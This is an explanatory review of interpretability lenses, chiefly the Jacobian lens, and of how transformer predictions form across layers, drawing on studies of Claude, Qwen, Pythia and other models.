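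A theorem that Yan and colleagues apply to the lens complicates this argument. Suppose the final state is a function f of h_l, and h_l follows a Gaussian distribution. Then, under mild conditions on f,

average of ∂f / ∂h_l = Cov(f(h_l), h_l) · Cov(h_l)^(−1)

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression of f on h_l, so in this case the derivative and the regression give the same matrix. They can differ when the states aren't Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the difference.

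But the theorem treats the final state as a function of h_l alone, and in a transformer the final state also depends on what attention brings in from other positions. Suppose the final state is h + c, where c comes from an earlier position and on average equals h. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the regression slope is 2, even if everything is Gaussian, because h also predicts c. Words in a text are strongly related to one another, so such correlations must be common, which supports Nanda's conclusion for a somewhat different reason.

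The tuned lens also differs from an ordinary regression. It fits the whole output distribution, but only at the current position, and it includes a constant, so comparing it with the Jacobian lens changes several things at once.

### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The table gives an example of each kind. All the examples but the last come from similar sets that *R-Lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) used for a later version of the method.

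| Prompt set | Example of a concept to recover | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | "Mars", for a question about the colour of the fourth planet | Modest |
| Association | "fame", from a scene in which strangers film a shopper | Modest |
| Multilingual | "small", for a Spanish question about the opposite of "grande" | Substantial |
| Typo | "restaurant", from "resturant" | Substantial |
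| Poetry | "dog", to rhyme with a line ending in "fog" | Substantial |
| Order of operations | 21, in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Substantial |

The evaluation used one position per prompt, chosen in advance, and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. It combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets of prompts. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts. At the chosen positions in those two sets, the next token is a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens mostly predicts that token.

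Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that reveal these concepts. Each lens gives a direction for every token. In the Jacobian lens, these directions are the rows of W_U J_l. On multi-hop prompts, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

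In a second intervention, they swapped two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions for the two tokens. They compute the state's coordinates along those directions, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and then set

h' = h + V(c' − c)

where c' is c with its two entries exchanged. If a state scores 5 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", the new state scores 1 and 5, and everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. A swap succeeds if the model's top answer becomes the one that the new concept implies. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than the others in all three sizes of Claude tested.

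The swaps are the strongest part of this evidence because they turn one particular answer into another, which is a much more specific result than a large effect from ablation. The Jacobian lens finds directions by their average effect on the output, so a large effect from ablating them partly follows from how they were chosen.

The ranking reverses when the test is how well each lens matches the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens is the worst, with a higher KL divergence from the output than even the logit lens through most of the network. An intermediate state can therefore contain concepts that the model needs to reach an answer, as well as an early version of the final prediction. Agreement with the output is the wrong way to choose a lens for finding those concepts, and the percentages from a Jacobian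 lens are not the model's current odds for the next token.

The choice of test also explains most of the Jacobian lens's apparent failure on GPT-2. *J-Lens* (2026), a post by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The Jacobian lens also does worst on this measure in Claude. But it was also worse in the post at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is harder to dismiss. It might do better at naming concepts that the model never says, which the post didn't test, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

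### Repeating the tests on an open model

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 sequences of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four positions of each because the states there are unusually large. They had to write new prompts suited to a weaker model. The results on the six kinds of prompt were mixed:

- The multilingual and typo results replicated.
- Scores on the association prompts were low, but Nanda counts them as a success because the test accepted only one word and related words ranked well.
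- On multi-hop prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer itself always worked better.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate.

The multi-hop result allows a simpler explanation. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, changing "France" may change the answer only because it also partly changes "Paris". In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked significantly better than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy and used too many closely related pairs. The two failures may come from errors in the replication or from the model's limited abilities.

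In other experiments, swaps had only a weak effect on which item Qwen reported having thought of, and telling Qwen to keep a concept in mind while copying unrelated text was moderately successful at making the concept appear in the readings. Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate. That seems fair for the claim that the lens finds concepts the model is not about to output, but this replication gives much less support to the claim that Qwen computes with those concepts step by step.

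The method was easy to reproduce. Nanda reports that a coding agent reproduced it fairly well from the paper, and that fitting a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using four sequences took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

### The J-space and how much fits in it

A vocabulary has far more tokens than a state has coordinates, so the Jacobian lens's token directions can typically be combined to produce any state, in many different ways. We therefore learn little about a state from knowing that it is such a combination. Gurnee and colleagues allow only combinations that use a few directions, usually at most 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of all vectors that can be built this way the J-space.

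*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the work, describes the J-space as a union of many cones, one for each choice of directions. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace, because adding two vectors in it can give a vector outside it, as the sum may need up to 50 directions. A search algorithm finds the point in the J-space that best approximates a given state. That point is the state's J-space component, and the rest of the state is the part outside the J-space.

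To estimate how many directions a state uses, Gurnee and colleagues added them one at a time until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25. Those directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the states beyond what random directions explained, so most of the variation between states comes from something else, including a lot of syntax and bookkeeping. *J-Space* points out that the 10% figure doesn't measure how many of the model's dimensions the directions take up or how much of its information they hold.

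Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related tokens often appear together. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words ranked in the top 25 tokens at some middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared at each comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When all 80 belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The model was apparently representing the category, which the lens can show only as many individual members. When the list moved on to another category, the old words dropped out of the top 25 within a few items.

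The J-space component is small but strongly influences what the model reports. The researchers split vectors for various concepts into a J-space component, which accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and used each part to swap in a different item. The J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the lens's own token directions.

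The researchers scaled both parts to the same length before this test. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is nearly four times as long, so the result compares the two parts per unit of length rather than at their natural sizes. In a further control, the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, and the remainder's small effect on the swaps fell to zero, so even that effect had passed through the J-space.

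### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have their own token, so what it can show depends on the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", the name for hidden instructions planted in a text to mislead a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does this mean". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found these tokens in the readings for ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and puns. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognise a pun. The researchers call the finding preliminary, but suspect that other models represent something similar that the lens can't show because their vocabularies have no token for it.

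The readings also don't show how concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might together mean that a spider has eight legs, but the lens would give the same three words if the model had represented the three concepts separately. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name or content that people fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

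Unreadable tokens are especially common in the first third of the network, and the method itself produces some of them. Blank and colleagues' R-lens changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear functions. Like Golden's method, it holds constant the scale in each normalisation and the factor by which an activation function multiplies its input. Many MLPs also multiply two signals, and the R-lens splits the credit for the product equally between them, whereas an ordinary derivative would count the product twice.

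With these changes, "basketball" appeared at "Jordan" by layer 4 instead of layer 20. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested. Its advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for which Blank and colleagues also held the mixing of the four residual streams fixed. On 30 multi-hop questions, ablating the R-lens's directions generally reduced accuracy much more than ablating the Jacobian lens's. This is useful support because the R-lens no longer computes a true derivative, and its readings can't count as measured effects without such tests.

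### Concepts of several tokens

Extending the lens to longer names is hard because the probability of a phrase depends on the model having already produced its first tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around this. For their template lens, they had Claude write passages that break off just before a given word, for about 12,700 common words. If μ_w is the average state at the end of the passages for word w, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all passages, the word's direction is

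t_w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This direction separates the contexts in which the model is about to say w from all the others. On 126 multi-hop prompts, the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as they grew longer. It could also replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the composer's nationality in the answer from Russian to German. But it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and its word list has to be fixed in advance.

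The oracle lens doesn't need a list of phrases, because it trains one model to suggest them and another to turn them into directions. Training rewards the first model when the directions for its phrases add up to something close to the original state. On an email from a blackmail test, where the Jacobian lens had found only "black", the oracle lens produced phrases about exposing an affair. This method requires far more compute because it trains two extra models.

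*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, an approach that requires less computation. It takes high-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens as possible first tokens, and the model completes each into a phrase with the original prompt in its context. "Black" might become "black hole". To check a candidate, the method inserts it into a fixed text that contains an instruction to remember the concept and ends with a sentence about the capital of France. The method derives a direction for the concept from the model's states during that unrelated sentence, then compares the direction with the original state.

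Gong and colleagues tested this on five models, with 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that only hint at the intermediate concept. On average, Concept Lens ranked the concept in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. The template lens did so for 21.7%, but its candidate list contained only 25.7% of the concepts, so it ranked most of the available ones in the top ten. When the candidates always included the right concept, the averages were about 89% for Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens and 74% for the template lens. Concept Lens therefore does better mainly because its candidates include the right concept more often.

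The model may work out the concept from the prompt while completing the phrase. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it produced the full name 89.9% of the time. The comparison with the original state guards against this, because a phrase that fits the prompt but not the state should score low. Swap tests gave further support. Replacing one concept's direction with another's brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 10% for the template lens.

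### Models that repeat their layers

Wang and Reid studied two small models that run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeated a core of four layers 16 times in these tests. Wang and Reid treated each run of a layer as a separate layer, which gave Ouro 192 layers, and computed the Jacobians as usual.

When the lens targeted the final state, it produced only punctuation for Ouro's first three loops. The choice of target caused this, since a separate lens aimed at the end of each loop found meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards. Ouro's training scores the prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop has to convert its results into a form that the unembedding can read. The next loop then converts them back through a nonlinear process that an averaged derivative can't capture. On the boot-shaped-country prompt, "Italy" was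 present on both sides of a boundary between loops, but the averaged Jacobian did not carry it across.

In Huginn, where training scores only the final output, the lens works over about two repetitions, wherever it starts. An intervention in Ouro has to be repeated in every remaining loop, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, changing the states only within roughly the last two repetitions before the target is as effective as changing them throughout.

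## How the readable prediction changes from the first layer to the last

Applying a lens at every layer gives a series of ranked lists, which one might read in order as the history of a prediction. Researchers have proposed two accounts of that history. In the first, called iterative inference, each layer slightly improves a running guess at the next token. In the second, layers at different depths do different jobs, such as joining word pieces or retrieving facts, and a prediction forms only in the later layers.

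A layer could do both, by lowering the loss slightly while mainly computing something for later layers to use. But the accounts imply different interpretations of early readings. If the model keeps a prediction that it revises at each layer, an early reading is a rough version of the output. Otherwise, the reading may be little more than the result of applying a lens to a state that isn't yet a prediction.

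### The case for a running guess

The theoretical argument comes from work on image classifiers by Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), which Belrose and colleagues apply to transformers. Let loss(h) be the next-token loss that results from unembedding a state h directly, and let g_l be its gradient at h_l, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the next update is small, a Taylor expansion gives

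loss(h_(l+1)) ≈ loss(h_l) + u_(l+1) · g_l

Repeating this step up to the last layer gives

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_l) + u_(l+1) · g_l + … + u_L · g_(L−1)

Training lowers the left-hand side. It can do so by making every dot product on the right negative, so that every layer moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss.

The prediction doesn't have to improve at every layer, because training constrains only the sum and not its separate terms. Suppose "Paris" is the right answer in the Paris and London model. The loss is 0.22 for the embedding, 1.06 after attention and 0.31 at the end, and training penalises only the 0.31. A layer can make the readable prediction much worse if a later layer makes up for it. The argument is a reason to expect gradual improvement, but we have to measure real models to find out whether it happens.

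Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between update and gradient in Pythia 6.9B on about 16 million tokens. At every layer, it was negative at least 95% of the time, as iterative inference predicts. The values were small, never more than 0.05 in size, but chance would give much smaller ones. Each vector covers a whole text and has about 8.4 million entries, and among random vectors with that many entries, only 5% of pairs had a similarity below −0.0006.

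At a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest is perpendicular to it and, to a first approximation, does not improve the prediction readable at that layer. It may hold intermediate results or facts that an attention head will later move to another position. So the layers of this model do tend to improve the readable prediction, but only a very small part of what they write contributes to that improvement.

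### Early readings favour common words

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, propose a version of iterative inference that they call guess-then-refine. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to find the top token at each layer. They sorted these tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia.

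The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. Early predictions from outside the thousand most common tokens almost always changed. The other three models showed similar patterns.

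Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information. After one layer, attention has gathered little of the context, and the MLPs that retrieve facts come later. The best early prediction is therefore a common word, which later layers replace as attention gathers more context.

Counting only top tokens makes the early layers' predictions look more certain than they are. Suppose a forecaster knew only that "the" comes next 5% of the time and that every other token is less common. "The" would be the top token for every text, with a probability of only 5%, and would be wrong 95% of the time. We would therefore expect the top tokens of any forecast made with little information to include many common words and to change often.

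The tuned lens will forecast the output even from a partial description of the prompt, so a prediction decoded from an intermediate layer doesn't show that the model itself has made that prediction. Similarly, an election forecast can change all night as districts are counted, though no voter has changed their mind. Claiming that the model first predicts "the" and then replaces that prediction would require evidence that later layers respond to it.

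### Where the common words come from

The common words may come from the tuned lens rather than the state. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens outperforms the logit lens almost entirely because of its constant b_l. This constant doesn't vary with the context, but it can raise the scores of common words. If the same holds in the models Gupta and colleagues studied, the early preference for common words comes largely from the lens.

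Their own comparison with the logit lens fits this suspicion. The logit lens has no such constant, and its top tokens in the early layers were mostly rare ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's well-known failure on early states. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the tuned lens results as the only evidence for the frequency guess.

They offer three defences of the tuned lens:

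- Averaged over many texts, the lens gives each token about the same probability as the model's final output does, so it doesn't favour common tokens unduly.
- The preference appears only in early layers, although the training procedure is the same for every layer.
- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in the early layers.

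The first two tests are inconclusive. A lens that always gave the average frequencies would pass the first one perfectly, and the constant would naturally matter less in later layers, where the state contains more information about the output. The retraining experiment is the best of the three because it removes most of the direct reward for predicting "the". But the retrained lens still has a constant, and a constant that raises "a", "of" and "in" may also raise "the" if the rows of W_U for these words are similar.

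Still, the early readings can't come from the constant alone. A lens that ignored its input would give the same top token for every text, so it would match the model's final choice only as often as the model chose that token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. After the first layer, the lens's top token already matched the model's final choice about 20% of the time by one of their figures, and 28% to 33% by another. A single fixed token could hardly match that often, since in Pythia-6.9B the ten most common tokens together account for only a third of final choices.

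The prediction after the first layer most likely reflects both the state and the constant. The state still mostly identifies the current token, which is enough to favour "Obama" after "Barack", and the constant adds a general preference for common words. This would fit both sets of results, though they come from different models. One could test it by replacing h_l with its average over many texts while keeping b_l, then counting how many top tokens stay the same.

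The same preference may also explain part of the alignment in Pythia 6.9B. Gupta and colleagues show that the model's early states, when unembedded directly, give common tokens far too little probability. A layer that slightly raised the probability of all common tokens, whatever the text, would therefore tend to lower the loss and align with the gradient.

### Which predictions become readable early

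Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. The table gives rough averages for two 32-layer models.

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| Answer to a factual question, one token long | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

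They conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions. For determiners, this effect is hard to separate from the lens's default guess. If the lens starts out favouring common words, a correct common word will be the top token early even if the model has not yet computed the answer. Gupta and colleagues obtained similar results for the layer after which a token stays on top, but a correct default guess can also stay on top from the beginning.

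The results for longer answers are harder to dismiss. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first, second and third tokens became readable at around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. For example, "City" is easy to predict once the text contains "New York", and it becomes readable through the lens at an early layer. When the model answered wrongly, the first token of a longer answer did not take more layers than a one-token answer, as it did when the model was right, but later tokens still generally became readable at earlier layers than the first.

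Familiar text can also become predictable very early. In Pythia 12B, the tuned lens gives confident predictions from early layers for the words that follow "It was the best of times" in the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the passage. They also found that examples that take many training steps to learn tend to need more layers before the model classifies them correctly.

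### Answer options before the answer

On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found two phases. All the permitted answers first rise to the top of the lens's ranking, usually within the first half of the network, and their order changes in the second half. The permitted answers are A, B, C and D for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and "positive" and "negative" for a second task, in which the model labels a text.

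They tested this by patching, without a lens. They took the state from a labelling prompt, at the position just before the answer, and put it into an MMLU prompt at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters when they patched an early layer, but when they patched a late enough layer it answered "positive" or "negative", even though neither was an option in the MMLU question.

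Later layers can evidently replace the contents of an early state with what the rest of the prompt requires, but at some point the kind of answer becomes fixed. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this happened at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed only permitted answers among its top tokens. In Llama3-8B, the lens showed the change later than it happened, because the top tokens still included "neutral", which wasn't a permitted label, and sometimes a lower-case version of a letter.

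This is better evidence than the word frequencies, because the lens predicts something about the model's behaviour. But this evidence supports only half of the two-phase account. A late state that produces "positive" may hold a set of options the model has yet to choose from, or it may already hold the final answer. Patching between two prompts of the same task, one with the answer A and one with C, would help distinguish these possibilities.

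### Deleting and swapping layers

If every layer slightly improves the same guess, losing one should do little harm, and the exact order shouldn't matter much. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) extended Belrose and colleagues' test of deleting one layer at a time to several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 12 before layer 11.

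The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy when a middle layer was deleted or two were swapped. Deeper models kept more, and swapping did less damage than deleting. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

It is surprising that the middle layers tolerate this, since each normally receives the output of the one before. But we can't tell from this result whether those layers are improving a guess. Layers that each retrieved different facts could also run in either order, provided that none depended on another's result. Lad and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, in which many small subnetworks contribute to the outcome and removing one rarely changes it. Self-repair may also contribute to this tolerance.

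They argue that the first layer matters so much because it works almost as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and MLP run in parallel within a layer, so the first MLP takes only the current token as input. Every later layer was trained on input that had already passed through this step.

### From features to predictions

Lad and colleagues propose that layers fall into four stages. In the first, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. In the second, it builds features, such as facts about the thing named. In the third, it turns these features into candidate next tokens, and in the last, it sharpens the prediction.

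The evidence for the first stage is that heads in early layers give much more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. The evidence for the last two stages comes from counting neurons by their effect on the logits. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a small set. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. In some Pythia models, the readable prediction becomes less certain in these layers, which suggests that they correct overconfidence as well as remove wrong candidates.

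The evidence for the second stage depends heavily on the choice of lens. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens and found very little progress towards the final prediction in roughly the first half of the network. The tuned lens, however, shows steady progress in Pythia models from the start. The early layers therefore add information about the answer, but little of it is in the form that the unembedding reads.

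Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that several stages can happen at once. Their curves are averages over many tokens, and individual tokens, such as a name and a comma, may go through quite different stages.

Lombardo and colleagues identify three phases from the tuned lens's matrices rather than its predictions. For each layer, they subtract the identity matrix, which would leave the state unchanged, from the lens's matrix and find the directions in the state that the remainder acts on most strongly. They then measure how much these directions overlap with those of the next layer. On average, the overlap rises over the first 20% of the network, stays high for the next 59% and falls over the last 21%.

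In their account, the model sets up several candidate tokens in the first phase, raises one above the others in the second, and converts it into a form that the unembedding can decode in the third. The updates are up to ten times larger in the third phase. The logit lens gives the right token in only 3% to 10% of cases during the second phase, but in 30% to 50% during the third.

The number of phases depends partly on the method, which looks for one breakpoint in each half of the network. Any curve that rises and falls will therefore come out as three phases, even a smooth hump with no plateau. Noise could also explain the low overlap at the start. If the early matrices are nearly the identity, as in Claude, little is left after removing the identity part, and the strongest directions in what remains may be mostly noise. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation rests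 on correlations, without interventions. The late change is better supported, because the size of the updates and the success of the logit lens both show it.

### Three bands in Claude, and Hoel's objection

Gurnee and colleagues also divide the network into three bands, using the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call the bands sensory, workspace and motor, with boundaries about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

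Several measurements change near these points. Before the first boundary, the lens's scores look like noise. In the middle band, a few tokens stand out, and the same token often stays on top over several neighbouring positions, as expected of a topic or theme. After the second boundary, the top token changes from position to position again and usually matches the next word. Gurnee and colleagues also computed how similar the lens's token directions are to one another within each layer, and compared the resulting patterns between layers. Layers in the same band had similar patterns, so the comparison showed three blocks.

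All of this comes from one lens, so the first boundary might only mark where the lens begins to work. To check, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a weighted mixture of two country names' embeddings. They measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed names. In early layers, its position changed smoothly with the weights. From about 38% of the depth, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the weights changed.

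That measurement did not use the lens, so it is the best evidence that something changes at the first boundary. But it is about how the model interprets a word it is reading, and we can learn little from it about when the model predicts the next word.

| Source | Models | Where the readable prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Candidates form from about 50%; sharpening in the last few layers |
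| Lombardo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo2 | Phases meet at about 20% and 79% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bands meet at about 38% and 92% |

In all of these divisions, the last layers turn the state into an output, but the earlier boundary falls in quite different places. The models and the measurements both differ, so we can't tell from the table which of them causes the disagreement.

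In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel doubts that the bands in Claude are a general feature of language models. He points out that the researchers drew the line between workspace and motor layers by excluding readings that mostly match the output, and he quotes them as calling this judgement "somewhat post-hoc".

The second is that open models seem to lack the sharp blocks. Hoel cites an analysis by someone at the company Prime Intellect, who applied Anthropic's published code to a range of open models. The resulting plots of similarity between layers showed no clear division into three blocks, and some had too many. Hoel says this wasn't an exact replication and doesn't rely on it heavily. Gurnee and colleagues had noted that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that showing only 25 layers makes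 it look sharper than it is.

The objection is a good reason not to expect boundaries at 38% and 92% in other models. It doesn't show that their layers all do the same thing, because layers can differ even when the change is gradual, and the analysis Hoel cites covers only the similarity plots, not the blended countries. Hoel suggests more simply that the network starts turning its internal processing into output at some layer, and that the result accumulates from there. This is close to iterative inference with a late start, and the three sets of measurements would fit it about as well as they fit separate stages.

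### When the answer becomes fixed

Two studies from 2026 looked for the layer where a model's answer settles. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used the logit lens to rank the answer letters at each layer on multiple-choice questions, and defined the hard decision layer as the one where the model's final answer makes its biggest jump up the ranking. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) studied short factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and sports, and didn't use a lens.

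Rana grouped questions by the answer the model gave and averaged the states at the end of the questions in each group to get a centroid for each answer. The model's eventual answer to a new question counts as readable at a layer if the question's state at that layer is closest to that answer's centroid. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer was readable for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, and the share later reached 94%. The other three models had a similar jump at a single layer.

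| Model | Layers | Biggest jump, multiple choice | Jump, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 (56%) | 15 (47%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 (63%) | |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 (69%) | |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 (80%) | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | | 26 (62%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | | 10 (62%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | | 20 (71%) |

In some models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions jumped sharply at one layer. On common-sense questions, the logit lens's top-ranked letter in Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time just before layer 25, about chance, and 87% of the time at that layer. The final output was right 86% of the time. The jump came at the same layer on all four sets of questions for Qwen and Mistral. On the hardest set, it came at layer 23 instead of 18 in Llama and at layer 33 instead of 32 in Granite, so the layer isn't quite the fixed property that Vaithinathan Aravindan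 and Kejriwal describe. They used only 100 questions from each set.

"Decision" may also be too strong a word for the jump in the logit lens, which could mark either the layer where the model chooses an answer or the layer where it puts an earlier choice into a form that the unembedding can read. Results from changing the answer labels hint at the second. When the options were labeled A to D, reading Qwen3-4B at layer 25 gave 70% accuracy on one set of questions, compared with 72% at the final layer. When the same options had Roman numerals, accuracy was 57% at layer 25 and 77% at the final layer. Because the questions were the same, the later layers must still have been helping to produce the right label, even if the model had already identified the right option.

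Rana's method avoids much of this problem. Readability in Llama-3.1-8B was still 94% late in the network after the unembedding directions of all the answer names were removed from the states. Centroids built from one kind of question also worked on other kinds. For example, the centroid of Argentina built from questions about people's citizenship identified Argentina in questions about towns and films.

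To test whether the model uses this information, Rana took questions that the model answered wrongly and shifted the state from the wrong answer's centroid towards the right one's:

h' = h + c_right − c_given

Before the jump, these shifts corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% of the depth, they corrected 83% to 97%, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same length gave the right answer in only 2% to 4% of cases. However, the shifts at that depth are nearly half as long as the state itself, so they may simply write the answer into the output. The comparison around the jump is better evidence because the shifts on either side have about the same relative size. They corrected 0% to 1% of answers before the jump and 4% to 16% after it.

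The prediction at the last position can jump suddenly even when the model takes several layers to work out the answer. Rana suggests that attention moves the answer there from an earlier position, as in the Colosseum prompt, and that this overwrites anything a researcher added beforehand. Rana hasn't tested this, but it would explain why early shifts fail. The patching results on answer options show a similar pattern.

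The answer is still provisional when it first appears. States with the same answer keep getting closer together for about ten more layers, and the shifts work only occasionally just after the jump but nearly always near the end. The jump was much smaller for sports, at 7 to 19 percentage points, than for countries, cities and languages, at 41 to 52. Countries, cities and languages are all names, so other kinds of answer may not appear so abruptly.

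### What the remaining layers do

If a model's answer stopped changing halfway through, skipping the remaining layers would save computation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest removing up to 44% of Llama's layers for multiple-choice questions. Their own figures indicate that this could make some answers much less accurate. On the common-sense questions, Llama's readable answer was right 63% of the time at layer 18 and 80% at the end. On the hardest set, however, the later layers lowered accuracy from 41% at layer 23 to 32% at the end.

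Lombardo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different depths and found that the long middle phase grows by about 0.9 layers for each layer added, while the first phase grows slowly and the last hardly at all. They conclude that deeper models use their extra layers to choose among candidates.

Csordás, Manning and Potts reached a compatible conclusion in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). According to Gupta and colleagues, the paper showed that models with more layers make finer adjustments and don't necessarily perform new kinds of computation. Finer adjustments would also help explain why deeper models cope better with losing a layer.

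Fine adjustments can still matter a lot for particular predictions. Deletion experiments average over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so a layer that is essential for one token in a hundred will seem to have almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. Most predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, but in the most severe version of the test, accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

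## Intermediate results that are neither the input nor the predicted token

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has the answer 8. A model could reach this answer in two steps, from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model works this way, some intermediate state should represent "spider", and replacing it with another animal should change the number.

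In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to read the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found "spider". When they replaced it with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

### How the swap works

The researchers reused the coordinate swap from their comparison of lenses, exchanging the amounts of the two token directions in a state and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. They did this at every position in the prompt, over a range of layers.

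The two directions usually overlap, so we have to solve for both amounts together. Suppose that "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (5.6, 0.8, 3). This state is 5 times "spider", plus 1 times "ant", plus a remainder of (0, 0, 3). Swapping the amounts gives 1 times "spider", plus 5 times "ant", plus the same remainder, which is (4, 4, 3). Dot products would have given 5.6 for "spider" and 4 for "ant", because each direction points partly towards the other.

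This procedure does not supply the number 6, so the later layers have to produce it from "ant". The result is also evidence against memorisation, at least for this prompt, because a model that had learned to link webs and legs directly to eight should still have answered 8.

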